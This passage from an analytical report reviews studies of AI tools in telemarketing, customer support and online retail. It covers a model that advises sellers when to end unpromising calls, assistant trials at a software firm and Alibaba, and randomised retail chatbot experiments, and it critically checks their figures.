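| Sold after 630 s | −€1.00 | −€1.50 | €49.50 | Wait both times |

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4.1, which means they trained it further on examples of one task. Each example, taken from one of 5,690 calls, contained the start of the call, a question in Spanish about whether to quit or wait, and the choice that was best in hindsight. For failed calls, they added examples from after the best stopping point, so that the model would also learn to quit even after missing that point.

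Given the firm's cost of time, the best choice in hindsight depends only on whether the customer bought. Every failed call should have ended at the first decision point, and even the longest successful call, at 52 minutes, was worth its time. The fine-tuned model therefore in effect estimates the risk that a call will fail. The cost of time matters in the next step, where the researchers used another 3,499 calls to choose how confident the model must be before it ends a call. They set the threshold for the last decision point first and worked backwards, because the value of waiting at 60 seconds depends on what the model will do at 90.

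The thresholds probably explain much of the model's advantage over simpler methods. Manzoor and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to predict whether a call would succeed, and chose that method's thresholds for accuracy without considering the cost of time. It raised expected sales, but by less than the stopping model did. Giving every call the same time limit lowered expected sales, whatever the limit.

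### Time saved and sales lost

The researchers tested two versions on the remaining 2,438 calls. The cautious version can quit at 60 or 90 seconds, and the aggressive version can also quit at 30.

| | Sellers alone | Cautious version | Aggressive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call time | 128 hours | 82 hours | 59 hours |
| Time saved | – | 46 hours (36%) | 69 hours (54%) |
| Sales kept | 132 | 128 | 110 |
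| Expected sales from new calls | – | 47 | 71 |
| Total expected sales | 132 | 175 (+33%) | 181 (+37%) |

Manzoor and colleagues give the number of sales kept by the cautious version as 130 in their introduction and 128 in their results. Only 128 is consistent with the total of 175.

The abstract has a more serious error. It describes the 54% as a cut in time spent on failed calls and says the model preserves nearly all sales. In the results, 54% is the cut in all call time, and the aggressive version loses 22 sales, or one in six. The cut in time spent on failed calls must be larger, at roughly 62%. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Power of AI Stopping Agents* repeats the abstract's description, as does Ascarza, whose own chart shows 69 hours saved out of 128.

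The 33% gain looks too small at first. If sellers made 128 sales in 82 hours and kept up that rate for the full 128 hours, they would make about 200 sales, or 51% more than before. But Manzoor and colleagues assume that new calls last as long as the old ones did without the model:

**46 hours ÷ 195 seconds per call × 5.5% = 47 sales**

Under this assumption, 36% of the time produces 36% of the original sales. Subtracting the 3% of sales lost by using the model leaves a net gain of 33%. For the aggressive version, the gain is 54% minus 17%, or 37%. The assumption is cautious, since a firm that bought the model would presumably use it on the new calls too.

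In another respect, the estimate is too generous because it values every seller's time equally. Sellers with below-median success rates made 16 sales in 77 hours, while the others made 116 in 51 hours, about 11 times as many per hour. The firm assigns leads at random, so the stronger sellers probably didn't just get easier customers. Yet the weaker group accounts for more than half of the hours the aggressive version saves.

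Manzoor and colleagues also calculated the gains for each group using that group's own success rate and call length. The weaker sellers would make 12 additional sales in their saved time and the stronger ones 45, for a total of 57 instead of 71. Expected sales would then rise by 27% instead of 37%.

Training and running the model cost about $150. The cautious version would save roughly 220 hours over all the month's calls, which works out to less than a dollar per hour saved. A live system would also have to transcribe calls as they happen. OpenAI, whose model the researchers used, helped fund the study.

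### How sellers judge their calls

The first minute of a call contains a lot of information about how it will end. Manzoor and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to predict failure from that minute alone. Given one failed call and one successful call, the model rated the failed one as more likely to fail 94% of the time. None of the 60% of test calls with the highest predicted risk of failure ended in a sale.

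Sellers spent 55 hours on those hopeless calls. Quitting each one after a minute would have saved about 31 hours, almost a quarter of all call time. The introduction describes all 55 hours as avoidable, but they include the first minute of each call, which the model needs for its prediction.

Sellers seem to wait for the customer to say "no me interesa" ("I'm not interested"). The words in this phrase were the best predictors that a call would end within about a minute. Their correlation with sellers' quitting was 0.17 to 0.24, but with the predicted risk of failure it was only 0.03 to 0.06. Only 7.4% of the failed test calls contained the phrase in the first minute, so a seller who waits for it will often wait too long.

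The stopping model responds to less obvious signs, which change during the call. At 30 seconds, it tends to end the call if the person is still asking who is calling, and to let it continue if they have confirmed that they are the subscriber. Signs of interest matter more at 60 seconds, and the customer's reasons for refusing matter more at 90 seconds. The cautious version ends 75% of calls at 60 seconds, whereas sellers ended 11% at about that time.

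Manzoor and colleagues conclude that sellers can't judge a call well while they are also talking, listening and answering objections. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers count a call as "quit" if it ends within 10 seconds of a decision point, no matter who hung up. A customer who says "I'm not interested" may well hang up, in which case the phrase predicts the customer's decision rather than the seller's.

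The data also contain no calls shorter than 60 seconds, so the finding that sellers never quit at 30 seconds doesn't show that they are reluctant to quit that early. They may have ended hundreds of calls within the first minute, and none of those would appear in the data.

Sellers seem to give up on the wrong calls near the end of a shift. Calls made then were 94 seconds shorter on average, and the clearest reductions were in the calls most likely to succeed. Manzoor and colleagues see this as further evidence of poor judgement. But promising calls are also the longest, and a seller who wants to go home on time may knowingly cut one short. That seller might respond to a larger bonus but wouldn't respond to better predictions.

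In another test, the researchers compared sellers' results with those of an algorithm that drops the riskiest calls first. For 48 of 60 sellers, the algorithm had a higher success rate while quitting just as often. But its results came from calls by the sellers who quit least, and 10.8% of those calls led to a sale, about twice the average. So the 48 sellers may be as good at judging calls as their colleagues but less persuasive.

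The model can prompt a seller to quit a call earlier, but never to continue one the seller wants to end. Its training data counts every call that a seller gave up on as a failure, although the good results of persistent sellers suggest that some of those customers might have bought after another two minutes.

### When the saved time produces fewer sales

The expected gains depend on sellers filling all the saved time with equally promising calls. The average seller spent about 8 hours of the month on the recorded calls. Some sellers made very few calls, but even the busiest made 830, which would take roughly 45 hours at the average length. The rest of the sellers' time may have gone to other campaigns, and some of it must have gone to dialling, unanswered calls and people who hung up at once. A new conversation therefore takes more of a seller's time than the 195 seconds used in the calculation.

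The table below shows the results if only part of the saved time goes into new conversations as good as the old ones. It includes a second campaign, which the firm ran six months later for subscribers of a cheaper brand. The researchers applied the model to 8,334 calls from that campaign without retraining it.

| Share of saved time in equally good calls | Cautious, first campaign | Aggressive, first campaign | Cautious, second campaign | Aggressive, second campaign |
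|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −3% | −17% | −19% | −32% |
| 50% | +15% | +10% | −5% | −8% |
| 75% | +24% | +24% | +2% | +4% |
| 100% | +33% | +37% | +10% | +16% |

In the first campaign, the cautious version gains sales if sellers reuse at least 9% of the saved time, and the aggressive version is better only if they reuse more than three-quarters. In the second campaign, the cautious version kept only 328 of 405 sales, and sellers would need to reuse about two-thirds of the saved time to break even. Manzoor and colleagues call the model robust because expected sales still rise by 10% to 16%, but a firm should probably retrain it for each campaign and check how many sales it loses.

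New customers to call may also be hard to find. The paper does not name the country, but the calls are in Spanish. In February 2026, Spain's government approved a general ban on unsolicited sales calls for electricity, according to ECIJA's *MITECO ends unsolicited commercial calls in the electricity sector* (2026). A broader consumer law would also void contracts made through unsolicited calls, as La Moncloa's *Parliament approves the Customer Services Law* (2025) reported when the bill passed the lower house. If the firm operates in Spain, it may now be able to call only people who have asked to hear from it. These people would be fewer and more likely to buy, so the firm would lose fewer sales elsewhere by staying on a call, and the model should quit less often.

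### From past calls to live ones

All of these results come from simulating an earlier end to past calls. This gives a good measure of the time saved and the sales lost, because the model doesn't change what anyone says before the point where it would end the call. The simulation can't show what would happen after a call was cut short. Ascarza's April 2026 presentation includes a demonstration of a live version but no trial with working sellers, although other researchers have observed sales staff using AI.

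Sellers might ignore the advice, especially if they earn a bonus for each sale and remember a customer who changed their mind late in a call. Saying goodbye also takes about 10 seconds. The cautious version quits roughly 2,000 of the test calls, so polite endings would use up more than 5 of the 46 hours it saves. The firm expected customers to be happier with shorter calls. But these people already pay it for their mobile service, and if some of them resent an abrupt ending, the firm could lose them as mobile customers as well as losing the electricity sale.

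A firm that wants to try the method can't simply copy the researchers' model. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1, including fine-tuned versions, on 14 January 2027, and has already closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers. Firms can still fine-tune open models on their own computers. With Llama 3.2, a small open model from Meta, the aggressive version raised expected sales by 16%, though it kept only 86 of the 132 original sales. Newer open models would probably do better.

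Another option is a decision model, which picks an answer from a fixed list and gives a probability for each answer. Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging*, tested nine of these and 13 ordinary language models on data from Dialpad, the call-software company where they work. Three commercial decision models cost between 9 and 23 cents per 1,000 requests. At those prices, three decisions on each of the telecoms firm's 11,627 calls would cost between $3 and $8 in total.

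Low cost would not make up for many lost sales. Laskar and colleagues asked the models to choose the outcome of a finished call from 30 labels, and the best model was right only 55% of the time. The models had not been trained on Dialpad's calls, and predicting a sale is simpler because there are only two possible answers, so a fine-tuned model could be far more accurate. A firm would have to test that on its own calls and set its own thresholds.

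### Longer deals

Enterprise deals provide much less data for this kind of training. The telecoms firm's calls produced about 640 sales in a month, and the outcome of each call was clear within minutes. A seller in Forrester's composite company wins 12 or 13 deals a year, so 50 such sellers would need a year to win about as many. A strategic deal may also take a year to close, and by then the product and the competition may have changed.

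Enterprise sellers also face a different decision. Between meetings, they decide whether to arrange another demonstration, answer a tender or drop the opportunity, rather than whether to hang up on a technical buyer after 60 seconds. That decision may depend on a budget or a rival's offer that nobody mentioned on a call.

The seller's time still has a cost, which can be large. Forrester's composite seller brings in $1.25 million a year, or about $625 for each of 2,000 working hours, so a tender response that takes 40 hours uses time that would produce $25,000 of revenue elsewhere. For a $100,000 deal, the response is worth writing only if it raises the chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. The threshold is lower for a seller with few other good prospects, whose time would produce less revenue elsewhere. If a language model cuts the work to 20 hours including review, the threshold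 falls to 12.5 points, and some tenders that weren't worth answering before become worthwhile.

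## Experiments with telemarketing, sales and support staff

The telecoms study simulated what would have happened if sellers had ended past calls earlier. Other researchers have compared staff working with and without AI, which gives better evidence than comparing heavy and light users. Most of these experiments involve support agents or people who sell to consumers, because those jobs produce thousands of results in the time an enterprise seller needs to close one deal. The experiments generally show gains, but the results differ on whether novices or experts gain more.

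### A chatbot that finds the leads

In *When and How Artificial Intelligence Augments Employee Creativity*, Jia, Luo and colleagues (2024) studied a telemarketing company that sold credit cards. A scripted chatbot called customers to find out who might be interested, and human agents then tried to persuade those customers to buy. In the comparison group, human agents did both.

The researchers randomly assigned 3,144 prospective customers to one of the two arrangements, according to a summary of the same title from Temple University's Translational Research Center (2025). Agents who worked with the chatbot successfully answered 2.33 times as many questions outside its training, the study's measure of creativity, and credit-card sales nearly doubled.

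Jia, Luo and colleagues presented *AI Assistance, Employee Creativity, and Job Performance* at a conference in June 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, so the chatbot in their experiment predates current language models. A current model could answer many of the questions that this one left to people, so a firm repeating the experiment today would probably give the agents a smaller and harder part of the job.

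*From Mundane to Creative*, by Luo, Jia and colleagues, reports that without the chatbot, agents spent most of their day on unanswered calls, hang-ups and conversations that ended almost at once. With it, nearly everyone they spoke to was willing to talk. The researchers attribute the whole increase in sales to the agents' more creative answers. Random assignment supports the claim that the chatbot raised sales, but it gives weaker support for this explanation, because the researchers didn't randomly assign which agents gave creative answers. Agents may also have sold more because they were less tired, or because the chatbot was better than people at finding interested customers.

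Skilled agents gained the most from the chatbot. In interviews with 28 agents, the skilled ones said they had used the freed time to develop new scripts and felt happier at work. The less skilled said they now faced one demanding customer after another and persuaded fewer of them. Luo and colleagues nevertheless report that all groups performed better with the chatbot. Both can be true if agents speak to more serious customers each day. For example, an agent who speaks to twice as many and persuades three-quarters as large a share of them still sells 50% more.

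The evidence about skill is weaker than the evidence about total sales because the researchers divided only 40 agents into a higher-skilled and a lower-skilled group. If half of each group worked with the chatbot, the comparison by skill involves four sets of about ten agents, and one or two exceptional agents could change the result noticeably.

### Advice learned from the best agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) found the opposite pattern in a study of 5,172 support agents at a software firm, who answered small businesses' technical questions by chat. An assistant built on an early GPT model suggested replies and linked to the firm's technical documents. The agents could use, edit or ignore its suggestions.

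The firm introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. Managers chose which agents to train and when, partly to avoid leaving a team short of staff, so the order was not random. The firm also ran a small randomised pilot with about 50 agents, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data identifying its control group. They instead compared 22 agents who got the assistant in the pilot with other agents and found gains similar to those in the main study.

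The raw figures would have greatly overstated the assistant's effect. Agents resolved 2.5 chats an hour once they had it, and agents who never got it resolved 1.7, a gap of 47%. But the first group had already resolved 2.0 an hour before the assistant arrived. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore estimated a model of this form:

**Chats resolved per hour = agent's usual level + effect of the month + effect of time in the job + effect of access**

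The first term controls for constant differences between agents, and the next two control for busy seasons and ordinary improvement with experience. With these controls, access adds 0.30 chats an hour, or 15% of the earlier average, compared with a raw gap of 0.8.

Agents finished chats about 9% faster and handled more of them at once. The share of problems they solved rose slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance, and customer satisfaction hardly changed.

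With the assistant, the least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more chats an hour, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more than before. Customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved fell slightly for the best agents. New agents with the assistant performed as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six.

The assistant's training probably explains much of this. Its developer trained it on the firm's past chats and marked which ones came from top performers. Its suggestions therefore gave weaker agents questions and explanations that a strong colleague might have used, but mostly repeated methods that strong agents already used. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones. Agents also kept some of their gains during software outages, so they had apparently learned from the suggestions as well as copied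 them.

Advice given after a call may help new staff too. In *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues (2025) studied a financial services company that gradually introduced an AI tool to assess call-centre agents and guide their training. Calls became 10% shorter, and the effect was larger for newer agents, who put customers on hold for less time.

In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study, the top agents followed the assistant's suggestions more often over time, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their chats. If top agents stop working out their own answers, firms that train the assistant on those agents' chats may have fewer good examples for the next version.

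### Having the tool and using it

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba with 5,940 agents who handled returns, refunds and delivery problems by chat. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave 2,895 of them, chosen at random rather than by managers, an AI assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it.

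Many agents rarely used it. On an average day, an agent with access used a suggestion in 29% of chats, and 18% of agents never used one. Ni and colleagues therefore report the effect of use as well as the effect of access:

**Effect of use = effect of access ÷ increase in the share of chats with AI**

Access to the assistant raised customers' ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. On days with at least one rating, it raised the share of chats in which agents used a suggestion by 0.228. The effect of use is therefore 0.042 ÷ 0.228, or 0.184 points. This estimates the gain if agents who responded to having the assistant went from using it in no chats to using it in all of them. It is more than four times the 0.042 points that Alibaba actually gained by providing the assistant.

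The division is valid only if the assistant has no effect on agents who ignore it. Ni and colleagues checked the agents who had access but never used it, and found no clear change in their results. The effect of use might still overstate what a manager would gain by requiring the suggestions in every chat, because agents probably used them where they were most helpful.

| | Effect of access | Effect of use |
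|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of the chat | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Average rating (out of 5) | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Customers returning with the same problem within three days | no change | no change |

The average chat lasted nearly eight minutes, so the 1.1% cut saved about five seconds. The saving in working time was even smaller because agents usually had two or three chats open at once. Amdahl's law limits the gain here, as it does in account research, because identifying the problem took only 36 seconds to begin with, so even a large percentage cut there had little effect on the length of the whole chat.

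Customers were happier, but no fewer of them came back with the same problem. Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba's rules about what agents could offer did not change. An agent who replies faster and more clearly still can't give a refund without the authority to approve it. Similarly, an enterprise seller may write a better email about price and still lose the deal because the firm won't lower the price.

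### Gains and losses by skill at Alibaba

Ni and colleagues also divided the agents into fifths by their customer ratings in the four weeks before the trial. The table shows the effect of access for each group.

| Earlier ratings | Time to identify the problem | Average rating | Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | Repeat contacts within three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −6.4% | +0.81 | −21.5 points | no clear change |
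| Second fifth | −10.4% | +0.19 | −5.1 points | no clear change |
| Middle fifth | −10.9% | +0.08 | −2.1 points | no clear change |
| Fourth fifth | −7.1% | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |
| Highest fifth | −3.9% | −0.28 | +7.0 points | +0.9 points |

The best agents identified problems faster but gave worse service. They used suggestions in only 18% of their chats, compared with 39% for the weakest agents, so overreliance on the assistant is unlikely to have caused the worse service.

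Ni and colleagues think the assistant encouraged top agents to switch between customers more. When these agents used it, they spent an estimated 27% more time away from a given chat, and half of their switches were to the opening stage of another chat. They also took 9% longer in total to reply, and more customers contacted support again within ten minutes. The 27% estimate is imprecise, since chance alone would produce a result at least that large between 5% and 10% of the time. But the explanation is plausible, and sellers could make the same mistake if faster account research led them to take on too many opportunities and reply late to existing customers.

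Regression to the mean probably exaggerates the differences between the fifths. Some agents in the lowest fifth were weak, but others had just had an unlucky month, so the group's average rating would normally rise afterwards even without AI. The highest fifth's average would normally fall. Comparing agents who have access to AI with agents from the same fifth who do not should remove this effect.

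The published figures suggest that some regression to the mean remains in the estimates. In the lowest fifth, the average rating of agents with access rose by 0.80, from 2.18 to 2.98, and the estimated effect of access is 0.81. In the highest fifth, the average fell by 0.16, but the estimated effect is −0.28. These numbers agree only if, among agents without access, the average stayed about the same in the lowest fifth and rose by about 0.12 in the highest. Regression to the mean would instead have raised the lowest ratings and lowered the highest. The averages and the estimates may weight agents differently, which could explain part of the discrepancy.

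The increase in repeat contacts is somewhat better evidence that the best agents' service suffered, because the researchers did not sort agents by that measure. But the increase is less than one percentage point and is the only clear change in repeat contacts among the five groups. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their own data for regression to the mean, which would have lowered the output of their most skilled agents, and found that those agents' output rose after the assistant was introduced.

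The best agents in the Alibaba trial were the best among relative newcomers. All the agents had been in the job for less than a year, and the average was about four months. Veterans might have ignored the assistant or made better use of it.

### Why novices gain from one tool and experts from another

The telemarketing chatbot handled the easy part of the job and left the hard part to human agents, and skilled agents do that part better. The two support assistants advised agents on the hard part, where the weakest agents had the most to learn.

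Suppose a novice and an expert each have 10 serious conversations with customers a week, and the novice makes a sale in 10% of them while the expert makes one in 30%.

| | Novice's sales | Expert's sales |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 3 |
| AI does routine work, leaving time for 20 conversations | 2 | 6 |
| The same, but the novice tires and sells in only 7% | 1.4 | 6 |
| AI gives advice that raises the novice's rate to 20% | 2 | 3 |
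| AI does routine work and gives advice | 4 | 6 |

Removing routine work doubles both people's sales, from three to six for the expert and from one to two for the novice. If harder work also tires the novice, the expert gains more in percentage terms too. Advice helps only the novice. The telecoms firm's data suggest that removing routine work could add far more sales for stronger sellers than for weaker ones, since the stronger half of its sellers made about 11 times as many sales per hour as the weaker half.

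Account research mostly resembles the work that the telemarketing chatbot took over. The software reads the customer's records and the news, but the seller still has to run the meeting. Sellers who are good in meetings should therefore gain most from account summaries, if they use the saved time for more meetings. Some summaries, such as AWS's, also recommend products and next steps, which an experienced account manager may already have considered but a new one may not.

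Another experiment suggests that interpreting customer data for sellers can matter more than the time it saves them. Liu (2024) studied a randomised trial in which a large Chinese insurance agency gave some agents AI estimates of how much each consumer wanted insurance. The estimates were based on consumers' responses to social media advertisements, and every agent could already see those responses. Agents with the estimates concentrated on the keenest customers and sold 14% more. The trial used a prediction model rather than a language model, and the customers were consumers rather than businesses, but enterprise sellers also research accounts partly to decide whom to pursue.

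Drafting is closer to advice, because a model trained on thousands of proposals can give a new seller a sensible structure and suitable wording, but may only save an expert some typing. This fits the case of the AWS account manager who had struggled to write detailed plans and produced basic ones with the drafting assistant.

But a novice may be worse at checking the draft. In a support chat, the customer soon says if a suggested fix hasn't worked, whereas a wrong assumption in a proposal may go unnoticed until the customer's lawyers read it or the firm has to deliver what it promised. Novices could therefore write faster and still cost the firm more, unless an experienced colleague reviews their work. That colleague's time then counts as review time in the net-value formula.

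The distinction also affects Forrester's business case, in which the composite company saves money by hiring less experienced sellers. Good advice might make up for their inexperience, but a tool that only does their research would leave them with the conversations they find hardest.

### Trials that measure sellers' win rates

The trial closest to enterprise sales has no published results yet. In May 2026, Bloom and Moore registered *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning* (2026), a study of sales and support employees at a subsidiary of a large technology firm. The firm gave a randomly chosen group of employees a set of generative AI tools, including assistants that listen to calls and suggest what to say. The others worked without the tools for several quarters in 2024 and 2025, until the firm gave everyone access.

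The trial covers thousands of employees and thousands of customers. The customers are firms, so the sales are business-to-business, although many of the sales may be much smaller than a typical enterprise contract. The outcomes include the win rate and the pitch rate, which is presumably how often employees try to make a sale. According to the calculation for Forrester's composite company, a trial with about 560 sellers in each group could detect a small improvement in deals won within a year, so this trial should be large enough if a good share of the employees are sellers.

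The firm assigned customers as well as employees to the groups with and without AI tools. If a customer spoke to several employees over the months, either all of them had the tools or none did. Otherwise, a well-prepared first call by an employee with AI could lead to a sale credited to a colleague without it, which would make the measured effect too small.

Bloom and Moore also plan to separate the effects of learning from those of staff turnover. Suppose five sellers win 20% of their opportunities and five win 10%, for an average of 15%. If two of the weaker sellers leave, the average rises to 16.3% even though nobody has improved. AI could also reduce turnover. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study, fewer agents left after agents started using the AI assistant, mainly because more of the newer ones stayed.

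The trial has two weaknesses. Researchers usually register a trial before it starts so that they can't choose the outcomes after seeing the data, but Bloom and Moore registered this one after the comparison had ended. They describe their work on pitch rates and win rates as a replication of the firm's own analysis, so the firm already knows its results for those measures. They also see only totals and averages. They write instructions for the analysis and the firm's staff run the code, which protects customers' data but makes it harder for an outsider to find mistakes.

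In March 2025, Wu and Xu registered *The Impact of Generative AI on Employee Performance* (2025), a trial with about 500 counsellors at an education company in China. The counsellors try to persuade parents to enrol their children in the next course, a task similar to renewing a contract. All of them can use an internal database powered by ChatGPT, and a randomly chosen third also receive demonstrations, reminders and other encouragement to use it. Wu and Xu planned to finish in August 2025 but have posted no results in the registry.

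This trial will measure the effect of encouraging counsellors to use the tool. That effect could be small even if the tool works well. If encouragement raised use from 40% to 50% of counsellors and raised the renewal rate by half a percentage point, the implied effect of using the tool would be 5 points. The half-point effect may be hard to detect because the company assigns whole groups of about 12 counsellors, and only around 13 groups receive the encouragement.

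A third trial began in August 2026 at the bank BBVA. *A Randomized Evaluation of the Impact of GenAI Training* (Roldan Mones, 2026) describes a plan to give about half of more than 700 relationship managers in Spain and Mexico three hours of training in AI for their daily work. The others keep the same AI tools but get no training. The bank's CRM system will supply the number of client meetings, the opportunities won and lost, and possibly the time each one took. The registration does not specify whether the clients are businesses or individuals.

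The BBVA trial could easily miss a useful improvement. Roldan Mones estimates that it can reliably detect a change of at least 0.23 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of managers' sales were 60% of the average, as in the earlier Microsoft example, this would be a 14% increase in sales. Including managers' past results in the analysis would make the estimate more precise. The study runs until June 2027.

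As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a randomised study of language models that assist business-to-business sellers. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) includes three business logistics sites in a randomised trial of a sales chatbot, but the chatbot deals directly with buyers instead of helping a seller.

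## Online retail: AI that deals with the buyer directly

The largest randomised experiments on AI and sales revenue come from consumer retail, where the AI often deals with the buyer directly. An online shop can randomly assign millions of customers to shop with or without the AI and measure their spending within days. It can therefore measure the effect on revenue without estimating how much time sellers saved or how they used it.

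At the retailer with the largest experiments, the average online purchase ranged from about $12 to $27 across experiments, compared with $100,000 for the average deal in Forrester's composite company. One person usually makes such a retail purchase alone and can often return it. The percentages below therefore can't be applied to enterprise sales, but the experiments show unusually clearly how much the gain depends on what the AI replaces.

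### Seven experiments at one retailer

Between September 2023 and June 2024, a large cross-border online retailer tested generative AI in seven parts of its business. It randomly assigned customers (or products, in the advertising test) to the old process or the new one and kept prices the same.

| Use of AI | What the comparison group got | Size and length | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | A message saying no help was available | 44,614 customers, two months | Sales +16.3% |
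| Interpreting search queries | Basic translation | 1.8 million customers, nine days per language | Sales +2.9% |
| Product descriptions | The existing description, if any | 4.8 million customers, one week per language | Sales +2.1% |
| Marketing messages sent to phones | About 2,000 messages written by staff | 13.7 million customers, one day | Sales +1.6% (could be chance) |
| Titles of Google advertisements | The sellers' own titles | 1.2 million products, 12 days | Sales −4.5% (could be chance) |
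| Contesting chargebacks, where a buyer tries to reverse a payment | Sellers, then a few outsourced workers | About 30,000 customers, two months | Success rate +15% |
| Translating live chats | Agents writing in English | About 200,000 customers, one month | Customer satisfaction +5.2% |

The researchers summarise the effects on sales as ranging from no detectable change to a 16.3% rise, counting the fall for advertisements as zero. Only three of the seven experiments show a clear rise in sales. For chargebacks and live chats, the researchers had only the retailer's own analysis, which included no sales figures or tests of statistical significance.

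The result for marketing messages may understate their effect, because only about 40% of the customers assigned to AI messages received them. If the whole gain came from those customers, their spending rose by about 4%. The number of customers who bought something clearly rose, by 3.0%. But fewer than two in a thousand bought anything that day, so a few large orders could change the revenue figure.

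The new advertisements got fewer views and clicks. The researchers attribute this to the model. The retailer had not trained it for advertising, and it removed popular phrases such as "New Arrival" from the start of titles.

### What the chatbot replaced

The chatbot had the largest effect because the comparison group got no help. The retailer reserved its human agents mainly for problems after a purchase, so a customer who asked about a product before buying it normally received an automatic message saying that nobody was available.

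The retailer also tested human agents alone, and the chatbot with human agents for questions it couldn't resolve. The published differences between the groups imply these averages, which include the many customers who bought nothing:

| Who answered | Sales per customer | Compared with no help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $1.69 | – |
| Human agents | $1.89 | +12% |
| Chatbot | $1.96 | +16% |
| Chatbot, then human agents if needed | $2.11 | +25% |

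The chatbot sold 3.7% more than human agents, but the margin of error runs from about 6% less to 14% more. A retailer whose staff already answered these questions might not sell more by replacing them with the chatbot, although it would save on wages. Adding the chatbot to a human team raised sales by 11.5%, but this result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The effect of AI product descriptions also depended on the existing text. Nearly half of the retailer's own products had little or no text. In the English-language test, AI descriptions raised sales by 6.5% for products whose existing text was under 50 words and had no clear effect for the others. The search test covered Arabic, Japanese and Polish, which the retailer had translated poorly before, so the 2.9% gain may be larger than it would be for English-speaking customers.

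A firm that sells to other businesses could look for similar gaps before buying a tool. Salesforce's AI agents contacted leads that its sellers had neglected, so almost any resulting deal would have been extra. For an account manager who already reads every annual report, a summary would mostly save time. AI may therefore raise revenue most among smaller customers whom no seller has time to call, even though the largest customers bring in more money.

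Customers who had spent little with the retailer in the previous month also gained more from the tools than frequent buyers did, presumably because they knew less about the products and how to search for them. Enterprise buyers often employ specialists to compare suppliers, so they may need a chatbot's explanations less.

### Sales, costs and productivity

Productivity is output divided by inputs. The researchers use sales as the output and hold prices and other inputs constant, so a 2% rise in sales counts as a 2% rise in productivity. They don't subtract the cost of developing, installing or running the AI. The 25% gain also needed human agents that the comparison group didn't have, so part of it came from extra labour.

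The researchers changed the name of their subject from "firm productivity" to "sales productivity", a narrower term that fits the evidence better. A firm's productivity also depends on its warehouses, engineers and other staff, and a tool could raise sales but add so much engineering work that the firm's overall productivity falls.

The researchers can't calculate a return on investment because they don't have the retailer's costs. They note that the retailer went from a handful of AI applications in 2023 to more than 60 in 2025, which suggests it considers them worthwhile. It might also have expanded them to keep up with competitors or to reduce staff.

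They estimate that four of the tools together add about $5 in sales per customer per year. This seems high for an average customer. About half comes from the search tool, based on its result for three poorly served languages. Roughly another third comes from the chatbot, which in effect assumes that a typical customer asks a question before buying something every two months. At the 8% operating margin Forrester uses, $5 in sales is only 40 cents of profit.

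The researchers count sales when customers place an order, so later returns could cancel some of the gains, but they found no increase in returns in the year after purchase. Return rates fell by 3.9% with AI descriptions and by 11.4% with AI marketing messages. Ratings didn't fall either, which matters because customers may keep a disappointing $12 product when returning it is too much trouble.

Some of the extra sales may have come from other shops. A customer who gets a quick answer about a phone charger may buy it from the retailer instead of a competitor, which helps the retailer without increasing total sales across shops. The researchers found no clear decline in other purchases on the same platform, but they could not see purchases elsewhere or tell whether customers had bought something earlier than planned. If competitors install similar chatbots, the retailer may lose part of its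 advantage.

### The Javo trial

A more recent trial tested an AI sales agent, Javo, on 100 websites from May to September 2026. The sites were 60 online shops, 25 travel businesses and 15 service providers. Tannenbaum founded and runs AISO Boost, which built Javo by training an open model, Qwen3-32B, on 4.6 million commercial conversations.

The trial randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to groups that had no agent, could chat with Javo, or could chat with an agent based on GPT-5.2 that used the same chat window and product data as Javo. On 20 sites that already had human chat staff, another group could chat with the staff.

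| Javo compared with | Measure | Difference | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | Revenue per visitor | +10.0% | +5.1% to +14.9% |
| GPT-5.2 agent | Revenue per visitor | +16.9% | +11.2% to +22.6% |
| GPT-5.2 agent | Conversion among visitors who chatted | +21.6% | +16.9% to +26.3% |
| Human staff | Conversion among visitors who chatted | +0.5% | −5.0% to +6.0% |

Conversion here is the share of visitors who place an order, make a booking or become a qualified lead. The AI sold clearly more than no service and about as much as people, as at the cross-border retailer. Javo's greeting also disclosed that it was an AI. Tannenbaum cites an experiment on loan renewals (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) in which telling customers at the start that they were talking to a bot cut purchases by more than 79.7%.

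The comparison with human staff is less reliable than the comparison with no agent, because people willing to write to an AI may differ from those who write to a person. About 5.8% of visitors in the human group started a chat, compared with 8.1% of Javo's visitors across all sites. Comparing all visitors in each group would avoid this risk of selection bias.

A conversation cost $0.06 with Javo and $3.40 with human staff. At their respective conversion rates of 11.26% and 11.20%, that is about $0.53 per sale for Javo and $30 for human staff. The $0.06 covers only computing and monitoring, but a website owner pays whatever AISO Boost charges. At a hypothetical price of $1 per conversation, Javo would cost 29% as much as human staff instead of 1.8%.

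Even a cost of 6 cents per conversation can matter when orders are small. The cross-border retailer's chatbot added 27 cents of sales per customer who asked for help. At an 8% margin, this is about 2 cents of profit, less than the cost of one Javo conversation. At a 30% margin, it would be about 8 cents. A furniture shop with $500 orders can afford to spend far more on each conversation.

For the three logistics sites that sell to businesses, the trial counted qualified leads rather than signed contracts. Three sites provide little evidence about even this first step of an enterprise sale.

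### Checking Javo's numbers

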